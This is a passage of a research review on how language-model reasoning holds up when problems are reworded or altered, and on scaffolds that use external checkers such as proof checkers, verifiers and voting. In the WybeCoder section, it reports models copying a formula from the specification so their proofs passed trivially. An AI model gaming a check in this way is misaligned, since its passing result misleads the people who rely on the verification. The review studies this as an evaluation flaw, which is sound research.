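
All three OpenAI models scored 11 to 19 points higher when the thoughts were gathered at the start than when they came between the actions, as in ReAct. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 also did better than with ReAct when the examples contained no thoughts. In 2022, thoughts had raised the best prompt's success rate with PaLM from 45% to 71%, but that gain did not carry over reliably to other models.

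Bhambri and colleagues also conclude that the content of the thoughts matters little. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 fit this conclusion, since both did slightly better with the placebo than with real guidance, but Claude's score fell from 56.6% with real guidance to 30.0% with the placebo. That 27-point drop is too large to dismiss as noise, even though Claude and GPT-4 played only 60 games per version, which gives each of their scores a margin of error of up to 13 points.

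The same tests on WebShop, the simulated online store, are hard to interpret because scores were already so low that a change could hardly lower them. Every model succeeded on 8% of requests or fewer, whatever the prompt, compared with 40% for PaLM in the original work.

### Worked examples of a different chore

Changing which examples the model saw had a much larger effect:

| Worked examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) | GPT-3.5-Instruct (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
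|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Different goal location, useless steps added | 30.0 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One example of each of the six types | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One of the two from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
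| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

When both examples in the prompt showed a different type of chore from the one being tested, every model's success rate fell below 7%. One example of the right type usually prevented this, even alongside five of other types. Using synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", nearly eliminated GPT-3.5-Turbo's successes but made little difference to GPT-3.5-Instruct or Claude.

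Unfamiliar commands may explain part of the collapse. The model learns the game's commands from the prompt's examples, so if it has only seen objects being moved, it may not know how to phrase an instruction to heat one. Two further tests with GPT-3.5-Instruct make it unlikely that this explains all of it. When the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there, which takes the same commands twice, the success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When the examples showed how to heat an object, which includes picking it up and placing it, and the task was to place an object without heating it, the rate fell from 18% to 0%. These failures look like pattern matching, since the examples contained everything the new task required.

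Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance came mostly from similarity between the examples and the task. Their results support this for the models they tested, but they don't provide all four scores needed for D, because the team did not run the prompts without thoughts on mismatched examples. If scores also fell sharply with those prompts, the weakness would lie in how the models learn from examples, and the thoughts would neither cause nor fix it. One extra test suggests this is the case. Gathering the thoughts at the start raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores, but its score still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another type of task.

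The experiments date from 2024, and their newest models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, scored zero in every version of ALFWorld. GPT-4o kept adding justifications to its actions, so the program that reads the actions rejected them. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more tolerant program because the other models were tested without one. None of the models in the two tables were trained to reason at length, and many current scaffolds use a function-calling interface instead of having the model copy a format. The results are therefore better evidence about the ReAct prompts of 2022 than about today's coding agents.

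### Rewording questions for one agent and for several

Tran and Kiela did measure all four scores, in a test of whether rewording affects a single agent and a team differently. They reworded the four-step questions from MuSiQue in two ways. The light paraphrase made fixed substitutions, such as "established" for "founded". For the deep paraphrase, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to rewrite the whole question with as few of the original words as possible while preserving the meaning, the answer and the number of steps. The single agent and the team had the same budget of thinking tokens, and the team was the sequential one from their main experiment.

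| Model and budget | Original: single / team (%) | Light: single / team (%) | Deep: single / team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 1,000 tokens | 26.0 / 22.9 | 24.9 / 22.4 | 26.8 / 22.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, 2,000 tokens | 27.1 / 22.9 | 26.4 / 20.4 | 27.2 / 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,000 tokens | 33.1 / 28.7 | 32.6 / 27.8 | 35.8 / 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2,000 tokens | 33.4 / 28.3 | 32.9 / 28.9 | 34.8 / 30.4 |

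Across the four rows, the single agent led by an average of 4.2 points on the original questions and 4.3 points on each set of paraphrases, so D is almost zero. Splitting the work among agents did not change how much rewording affected the system, and the benchmark's particular wording did not cause the team's lower score.

Light paraphrasing lowered most scores a little, and deep paraphrasing raised most of them. Tran and Kiela take this as a strong sign that the models had memorised the original questions, and suggest that deep paraphrases force more robust reasoning. That inference is doubtful, because a model that relied on memorised wording should do worst on the deep paraphrases, which change the wording most. A simpler explanation is that the rewritten questions were clearer. MuSiQue questions chain several facts together and can be awkward to read, and Gemini, which did the rewriting,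 gained more from it than Qwen did.

Tran and Kiela's experiments with damaged text are a different kind of test, because the damage removes information from the problem. The team overtook the single agent under the heaviest masking and replacement, but deleting text produced no clear reversal. The team led by 0.3 points at 50% deletion, and the single agent led by 1.4 points at 70%.

### Changed numbers

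The surface details of a mathematics problem are easy to change without altering its structure. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this with grade-school word problems and is often cited as evidence that language models match patterns. *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) summarises its finding as a significant loss of accuracy when templates or numerical values change. Adding irrelevant details to the problems lowered accuracy even more.

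Yu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they replaced the numbers in 40 algebra problems with Greek letters and defined each letter in the question, so that β stood for 2, for example. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 82.5%, and that of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, fell from 97.5% to 92.5%. GPT-4o solved six fewer problems and o1-mini two fewer, so the difference between them is suggestive at best. The paper is also inconsistent, because elsewhere it gives GPT-4o's loss from changed numbers as 5%.

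A more recent model did worse on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers, than on GSM8K itself. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Pangu-7B, an open model that can answer directly or think first. Answering directly, it scored 93.6% on GSM8K and 61.7% on GSM-Hard. When it could think first, it scored 94.5% and 65.9%. Thinking therefore reduced the loss only from about 32 points to about 29. Larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder, so some of the loss would occur even in a system that understood every problem.

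Li and colleagues also tried several scaffolds on GSM-Hard. The best was a reflection workflow, in which the model criticises its first solution and then revises it. It scored 67.8%, compared with 61.7% for direct answering. They did not report the workflow's score on GSM8K, so we can't tell whether it helped with GSM-Hard's unusual numbers in particular or corrected mistakes of any kind.

### When the drop comes from distraction or format

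A defender of language models can reply that a model may have learned the rule and still score lower when the prompt or problem changes. The new version may distract it, require an unfamiliar format, or trigger a habitual response unrelated to the problem. GPT-4o's zero on ALFWorld is a clear example, because it would have scored zero however well it planned.

Another case comes from Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, who replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A model can no longer choose an option because it remembers seeing it beside the question. On the English version of MMLU, accuracy changed as follows:

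| Model | Original (%) | Changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 72 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66 | 9 |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the smallest share of their accuracy. The average loss across all the models was larger on MMLU (57%) than on a set of private exam questions (50%), as one would expect if the models had memorised some of MMLU's public questions.

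But besides blocking memory, the change makes the questions harder, because a model now has to reject every other option rather than recognise one good answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 9% is also far below the 25% it would get by guessing among four options, so it must have been avoiding "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that this is because exam writers often include the phrase as an option but it is seldom correct. Adding it to other questions as a wrong option would measure this avoidance separately.

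Distraction can be just as hard to tell apart from a failure of reasoning. Yu and colleagues put three mathematics problems into one prompt and asked for the answer to only one of them. They gave some small models a scaffold that searches over partial solutions and uses a second model to score each step. Most of these models improved, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the scaffold still fell from 80.7% to 32.5% when it had to answer the third problem. DeepSeek-V3, without the scaffold, scored 89.2% both ways. A response that answered more than one of the problems counted as wrong, so the Qwen model may have been able to solve the third problem but failed to follow the instruction. The scaffold scored solution steps and had no particular means of catching that mistake.

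### Checking the rule behind the answer

One way round this ambiguity is to ask the model for its rule and judge the rule separately from the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the transformation and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles test simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

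The models received each puzzle either as text, with a number for each colour, or as an image. In some runs they could also write and execute Python, which makes this a test of a small scaffold. The table gives the share of correct output grids at medium reasoning effort.

| Model | Text (%) | Text with Python (%) | Image (%) | Image with Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
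| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

People, who saw images, scored 73%. Given the text version, o3 matched them on this measure, but its rules often differed from theirs. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often and return the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but renumbering the colours could make it fail.

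Beger and colleagues classified by hand the rules that models and people gave with their answers. When the models received the problems as text and could use Python, about 27% of correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. Accuracy alone therefore overstated how well the models abstracted.

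When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated how well the models grasped the rules. Using Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% and produced the right grid for 5.8%. The models often understood the transformation but failed to draw the result, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid. This is direct evidence that accuracy can drop even when a model still knows the rule.

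Python helped o3 a great deal with image puzzles, probably because o3 could use image-processing libraries to read the grid. Python did not improve any model's accuracy on text puzzles. o3 was the only model whose rules Beger and colleagues checked both with and without Python, and extra reasoning improved its rules for text puzzles more than Python did. Python therefore helped most where o3 had trouble reading the puzzle, and there is little evidence that it made o3 better at abstraction.

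One reason for caution about the rules is that a model might state one rule and use another, although the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. The rules also varied between runs. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases, so a shortcut in one run doesn't prove that the model can't find the intended rule. Whether using code numbers counts as a shortcut is also debatable when the model was given only numbers, and nobody has tested whether people who saw only the numbers would do the same.

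A correct rule should work on every test grid in a puzzle, but ConceptARC has too few test grids per puzzle to check this well. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles of the same kind and used it to make 1,600, each with ten test grids. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

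For many puzzles, Qwen probably had no rule or one that covered only some of the grids. Drawing errors alone could produce a low rate of completing all ten grids, since a model that had the right rule for every puzzle but drew each grid correctly 86% of the time would complete all ten in only 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 22% of puzzles. But that model's average accuracy would be 86%, and Qwen's was 63%. Mondorf and colleagues tested no scaffolds, but their puzzles would suit such a test. Requiring a model to write its rule as a program and run it on all ten grids would eliminate drawing errors but not faulty rules.

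### Scores for abstraction and for separate roles

Li and colleagues tried to measure abstraction more directly with MIMeBench, a benchmark built from 100 reading questions in Chinese civil service exams. The model being tested reads a passage and writes four answer options, one that states the main idea and three that are plausible but wrong. A second model writes marking criteria for each question, based on the original options written by experts, and another scores the tested model's options out of 40.

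Summarising a passage is a narrower skill than finding a rule that applies to new cases, so a high score on MIMeBench is at most indirect evidence about the novelty limit. Li and colleagues ran MIMeBench only on single models and tested multi-agent workflows on other benchmarks, so their results don't show whether a group of agents would write better main ideas than one.

They tested which abilities a workflow needs from its members by having each model play one role while they kept the rest of the workflow's text fixed. The roles were revising a program, combining several agents' answers to science questions, and planning the solution to a GSM-Hard problem.

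| Model | MIMeBench (out of 40) | Reviser (%) | Aggregator (%) | Planner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 24.3 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 | 79.3 | 92.2 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 21.5 | 86.6 | 92.6 | 67.9 |

Scores varied far more between models for revising than for planning or combining answers, where they differ by little more than a point. The models ranked differently as revisers than on MIMeBench. Pangu led both, but DeepSeek was last on MIMeBench and still beat Qwen as a reviser. Each role was tested on its own benchmark, so the larger spread for revising may come from the programming problems rather than the role.

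The same experiments also kept the problems fixed and improved the underlying model's reasoning by switching on thinking. Without thinking, the reflection workflow raised Pangu's score on HumanEval from 84.2% to 89.0%. With thinking, the model scored 95.7% alone and 91.5% in the workflow. Planning before solving went from a gain of 1.7 points on GSM-Hard to a loss of 1.4, and debate's gain on science questions shrank from 3.4 points to 1.5. Several of these differences are small, but in all three cases the workflow helped less when thinking was on. Once it was on, the model could do much of the workflows' work by itself.

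### Noise in long agent tasks

Agents doing office work face messier changes, such as an outdated policy document or a misleading tool description. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon involves working across several software applications. The team made 12 altered versions of each task by changing the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier work, or the tool descriptions. Each change removed something, added something irrelevant, or made something wrong. Another model checked that each version kept the same goal and could still be solved, though sometimes the agent had to ask the user for missing information.

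The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. All ten models scored lower on both benchmarks, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. The size of each model's drop is less certain, because each model attempted each unaltered task only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0 on APEX-Agents, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has nearly the same score on a general index of ability, fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. More capable models tended to drop less, but the trend was weak and could be due to chance.

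Xu and colleagues read the transcripts of 30 tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed in their original version but failed in an altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. The most common mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the final answer. Subtle changes could be especially harmful. A false description of a tool lowered the success of another model, Hunyuan-3-High, by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5. A wrongly described tool still runs without an error message, so the problem is harder to notice than a missing tool.

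These failures have more to do with checking information than with abstraction. An agent, like a person, might understand the task well and still follow a false procedure. A scaffold could plausibly help by comparing sources or asking the user to confirm a surprising value. But Xu and colleagues ran every model in the same scaffold, OpenAI's Codex CLI, so their results don't show whether another scaffold would lose less.

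### The experiment that would settle more

Tran and Kiela's paraphrase test has the right design, but the team of agents they used was already behind the single agent, so the test could not show whether a gain survives. A better experiment would start with a scaffold that clearly beats a vote among repeated samples on an equal budget, then run the single pass, the vote and the scaffold on three versions of each problem: the original, one with new wording and numbers of similar difficulty, and one that needs the same rule in a longer or unfamiliar form. The vote is needed as a comparison because extra samples alone might make a system less sensitive to small changes.

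Each system would also state its rule, which the researchers would score separately from the answer. To detect failures caused by the new format, they would check whether each system can answer easy problems in that format. The puzzle generator from Mondorf and colleagues could supply the problems for a test of abstraction. The altered tasks from Xu and colleagues would test longer work if someone ran them in a second scaffold.

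Such an experiment needs many problems, because D combines the errors of four scores. If accuracy is near 50% and the four sets of results are independent, the margin of error for D on n problems is about 1.96/√n. With 60 problems, the number of ALFWorld games that Claude and GPT-4 played, the margin is about 25 points. A margin of 5 points requires about 1,500 problems, or fewer if all the systems get versions of the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones.

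## Scaffolds with an external checker

A coding agent that runs its tests gets feedback from outside the model, while an agent that only rereads its own work relies on the judgement of the model that made the mistakes. Both processes are often called self-correction, but their results differ a great deal. An external checker is one of the three conditions under which communication between agents could help in theory, but a single agent can use one just as well.

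### Revising without feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. They also repeated a procedure from earlier work with more optimistic conclusions, in which the scaffold checks each answer against the answer key and stops as soon as one is right.

| Model and benchmark | First answer (%) | After two unaided revisions (%) | Revising with the answer key (%) |
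|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the answer key, every score fell. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly at first and 178 after two rounds of revision. With only 9 wrong answers to fix, a round of revision helps only if a wrong answer is more than 21 times as likely to become right as a right answer is to become wrong.

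The answer key stops the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, and on multiple-choice questions it also rules out options. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a guesser who learns that the first choice was wrong, and never repeats a choice, finds the right one within two more tries half the time. Guessing this way would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved, and GPT-4's to 91.0%, more than it achieved.

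Some other reported gains came from a poor first prompt. On a task of writing text that includes a list of concepts, earlier work reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt and got 81.8% without self-correction. Adding self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

These models date from 2023, and reasoning models now do much of their checking within a single pass. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) extracted the candidate solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on puzzles and tested each one in a simulator. On moderately hard puzzles, the model tended to try wrong solutions first and reach a right one later, so it was correcting itself to some extent. On easy puzzles, it often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles,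 it often settled on a wrong solution early and never found a right one.

An extra round of revision seems to add little for models already trained to reason. Li and colleagues' reflection workflow lowered Pangu-7B's HumanEval score when thinking was on, and Qwen3-8B gained one point from revising alone in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models, including ones trained to reason, lose accuracy when self-correction goes beyond some length. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tests explicit revision on reasoning models, but its design does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Most of this evidence comes from small models, so the strongest current ones may judge their own answers better.

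Designers have tried to protect right answers with instructions. The prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the reviser to keep its original logic if a critique found no errors. This helps only if the critique is reliable. The scaffold in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) warns its supervising model that workers tend to rate solutions with a subtle error highly, and tells it to continue if it has any doubt.

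### Letting a sound checker decide

Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked with Bhambri and Verma on the ReAct prompt tests, proposed a design called LLM-Modulo with his colleagues in a 2024 position paper. The language model only generates candidates, and an external verifier decides which to accept. For a planning problem, the model proposes a list of actions and the verifier simulates them. If an action breaks a rule or the plan misses its goal, the scaffold sends the error back to the model and asks for another plan. The system returns a plan only if the verifier accepts it.

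A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. In LLM-Modulo, correctness therefore depends on the verifier and its description of the problem, not on the model's confidence. Someone has to write that description. A program needs tests or a formal specification, and a plan needs an exact list of what each action does. In an unfamiliar game, an agent can test a program of the rules against the record of earlier moves.

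A checker that makes no mistakes finds the rare correct answers that a majority vote would miss, so the system can achieve pass@k, the highest score that sampling k answers allows.

This is much harder with an imperfect checker. If it accepts every right answer but also a share g of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

q / (q + (1 − q)g).

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones (g = 0.05). If the model is right 2% of the time (q = 0.02), only 29% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right half the time, the same checker raises that share to 95%. So when correct answers are rare, the checker must accept very few wrong ones.

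A checker can only select from the answers the model proposes. In Kambhampati's tests, GPT-4 with a plan verifier solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a block-stacking domain, within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, it solved about 10%. The verifier worked just as well on the disguised problems, but the model seldom produced a plausible plan for it to accept.

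Feedback from the checker could improve the model's later proposals. To show that it does, a feedback loop has to outperform the same number of independent samples filtered by the same checker. The model also has to use the feedback, and *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models consistently favoured their internal simulations over feedback from the environment they were acting in.

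### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about tools and reasoning concerns the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The player may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 and 20 disks take over a million.

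Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to write out complete solutions to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without tools. Accuracy was high with few disks and fell to nearly zero beyond about eight. Near that point, the models also began to use fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty left. Putting the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The team concluded that the models could not carry out exact procedures reliably and lacked general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity.

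Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test measured how much text models would output. Some outputs gave the pattern and then ended early to keep the answer short. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.999 will also almost never write 10,000 tokens without a mistake. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials.

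Shojaee's team answered that the models failed long before they reached their output limits. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. This is a good answer to the claim about output limits, but it doesn't rule out accumulated slips. If each move has a 0.99 probability of being right, half of all attempts go wrong within 69 moves, and only 8% get through all 255 moves without an error. The team also found that the collapse remained with random sampling switched off, but a model can still make slips then.

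Another puzzle, River Crossing, provides better evidence for the Apple team. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four. Accumulated slips can't explain a failure that early. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of this puzzle, which would mean it was relying on pattern matching.

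However, Lawsen pointed out that the larger versions of River Crossing have no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. The original test had therefore marked models down for not solving them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. The Apple team has since removed these cases but keeps its conclusion, because the models already failed with three pairs.

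### What tools changed

The Decoder reported that a team at Pfizer argued that banning tools had made an execution problem look like a thinking problem. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) tested this by giving models several kinds of help with the same puzzles. The table shows how many of five attempts DeepSeek-R1 got right. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding and jumping.

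| Help | Hanoi, 7 disks | Hanoi, 9 disks | Hanoi, 13 disks | Checker Jumping, 3 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes carried between calls | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A program that the model runs in its head | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A program that Python runs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With a Python interpreter, all four models tested solved the Tower of Hanoi at every size up to 13 disks. When a model had to trace a program by itself, it still failed at nine disks. Its difficulty was in carrying out the steps, which the interpreter did instead.

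None of the models solved Checker Jumping with three checkers a side, even with an interpreter to run their code. The board has only 140 possible arrangements at that size, so a program that tried everything would solve it immediately. But the models wrote their programs only once, and the scaffold ran them without testing the results or asking for repairs. The puzzle is easy to simulate, so a checker might well have helped.

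Song and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved River Crossing in four of five attempts at every size. Some of those sizes are impossible to solve with the boat they say they used, so the reported successes at those sizes are hard to believe.

The Apple team sees no contradiction in the Hanoi results, because a model has probably seen many programs for the puzzle in training, and writing one is weak evidence that it can find a procedure itself. *From Proof to Program* (2025) gives this view some support. In its experiments, tools raised final accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but the written reasoning became shallower, and it was less coherent when the model called tools more often. Still, allowing Python makes sense for a user who wants the puzzle solved.

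An external checker can also check for the wrong thing. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, without extended thinking. The environment blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each call. The models failed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution in one pass, and they often went in loops. Every position has two or three legal moves, so a move's legality is little evidence that it makes progress. Su and colleagues ran each condition only once per model, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

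### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports much more success with single moves. Its system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and had no external checker.

Each call to the model handles one move. The prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle. For an even number of disks, a standard strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to a new call. The prompt omits the thousands of earlier moves, whereas the models in Su's experiment had their full history in the prompt.

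The scaffold samples several answers for each move and stops when one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If a sample is right with probability p and there is a single wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of a perfect solution is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. With p = 0.999 and no voting, a million moves will almost never all be right. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which makes very long tasks practical. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

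Voting is possible only because the task is split into small steps. Two samples of a whole million-move solution would almost never match, so no answer would get more votes than the others.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a few moves were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduces this problem by discarding any response that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, without trying to repair it. In the team's data, the error rate was around 10% for responses longer than about 700 tokens and roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

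MAKER shows that a scaffold can overcome the unreliability of a long execution. It provides much less evidence about whether a scaffold can find a procedure, because every prompt contained the strategy and people had decided what counted as a step. In Schuurmans's simulated Turing machine, people also supplied the procedure and the model executed it. When a model has to find the strategy itself, it may be wrong more than half the time, and voting then makes errors more likely. Meyerson's team calls finding a strategy "insights" and carrying it out "execution", and they provided the strategy so that they could measure execution alone.

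The MAKER team also describes the result as a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that a group solved what a single agent could not. This is true if the single agent has to write out every move, but an agent with Python could solve the puzzle with a few lines of code. MAKER's model calls also involve no discussion between agents. The team accepts that code would be easier and uses the puzzle to test long chains of model calls. Its preliminary work on multiplying large numbers, in which agents find the steps themselves, is more relevant to reasoning.

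### Shared subgoals and a proof checker

In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. They used Lean, a proof checker, to test whether each proof was valid.

Proving something about a loop requires an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop runs. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant could be that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. In WybeCoder, the model writes the program and its invariants, and a framework built on Lean works out what remains to be proved. An automatic solver handles the routine parts. In one version of the scaffold, separate agents work on the remaining subgoals in parallel. If a subgoal appears unprovable, its agent can request a change to the program, and the scaffold tries to reuse existing proofs for the new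 version.

The simpler version is a sequential agent that submits a program and proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. The table shows the share of problems each version solved on two benchmarks.

| Model | Verina: sequential (%) | Verina: subgoals (%) | Clever: sequential (%) | Clever: subgoals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
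| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 57.8 |

Sequential agents did better with three of the four models, even though they could make at most 512 calls per problem (16 attempts of 32 turns), while the subgoal system could make up to 1,024. Sharing subgoals helped Gemini slightly.

The subgoal system did make good use of a growing budget. With GPT-5 on Clever, Gloeckle and colleagues compared using all the calls on one copy of the system with splitting them between two independent copies. One copy was better up to about 1,200 calls. For sequential agents, a second independent attempt became worthwhile after only 22 calls. Agents that share finished subgoals can build on earlier work for longer, although here they started out less efficient.

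Lean's error messages also seem to have helped the model fix its answers, in addition to filtering out wrong ones. For a given number of calls, the best results came from attempts of about 6 to 16 turns, with each turn building on the last error. If the feedback had been useless, using every call for a fresh attempt would have worked better.

The experiment also exposed a weakness of sound proof checkers, which guarantee only that a program meets its specification. Some specifications contained a formula that computed the answer, so a model could copy it into the program and prove the result trivially. These proofs were valid, but the task was to write the algorithm with loops and changing variables. When the team added a language model to reject such programs, the subgoal system's score with GPT-5 fell from 75.1% to 51.9%. The final verdict therefore depends partly on a model's judgement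 again.

The most impressive proof was of Heapsort, a sorting algorithm that is hard to verify. After the models failed to verify the whole algorithm, people split it into three parts and wrote a specification for each. The proof then took 357 subagents running Claude 4.5 Opus.

### Five samples with the same checker

*Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (Voboril and Szeider, 2026) reports the comparison that isolates the effect of feedback most directly. In constraint programming, a person writes down the rules and the goal of a problem, such as scheduling jobs on machines, and a solver searches for a good solution. The same problem can have many correct formulations, and the solver may do far better with some than with others. The agent had to rewrite a formulation so that the solver would find better solutions within a time limit.

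A ReAct agent running GPT 5.6 Sol wrote new formulations, tested them on three training examples and repaired those that failed. A validation tool inserted each new formulation's solutions into the original formulation and rejected the new one if any solution broke the original rules. The agent continued until it had five valid formulations, then chose one as the best.

The controls sampled formulations independently and used the same tool to choose among them. The table shows how often the chosen formulation beat the original on 150 new examples from 15 problems.

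| Method | Examples improved |
|---|---|
| One sample | 64 |
| Best of 5 samples | 101 |
| ReAct agent, average of ten runs | 102.8 |
| Best of 10 samples | 110 |
| Best of 20 samples | 106 |
| Best of 20, chosen with the test results | 128 |

The agent was no better than the best of five independent samples. Its total varied by about six examples between runs, so the small differences among the agent and the best of 5, 10 and 20 samples mean little. Testing and selecting samples clearly improved on a single sample, but diagnosing errors added no measurable gain.

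One reason is that there was little to repair. The agent usually needed only six attempts to get five valid formulations, and the tool found an incorrect one in 4 of 150 runs. Voboril and Szeider expect repair to be more useful on harder problems, where even 20 samples may not include a valid one. WybeCoder fits that expectation, since a complete program with a machine-checked proof is much harder to get right on the first attempt.

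The checker was still necessary. In one of those four runs, the task was to pick a set of items as far apart as possible, and the agent deleted a constraint because it correctly reasoned that the best solution would satisfy it anyway. But the solver often runs out of time and returns a worse solution, which can violate that constraint. The checker caught the error. None of the final formulations gave an invalid solution in 1,500 tests.

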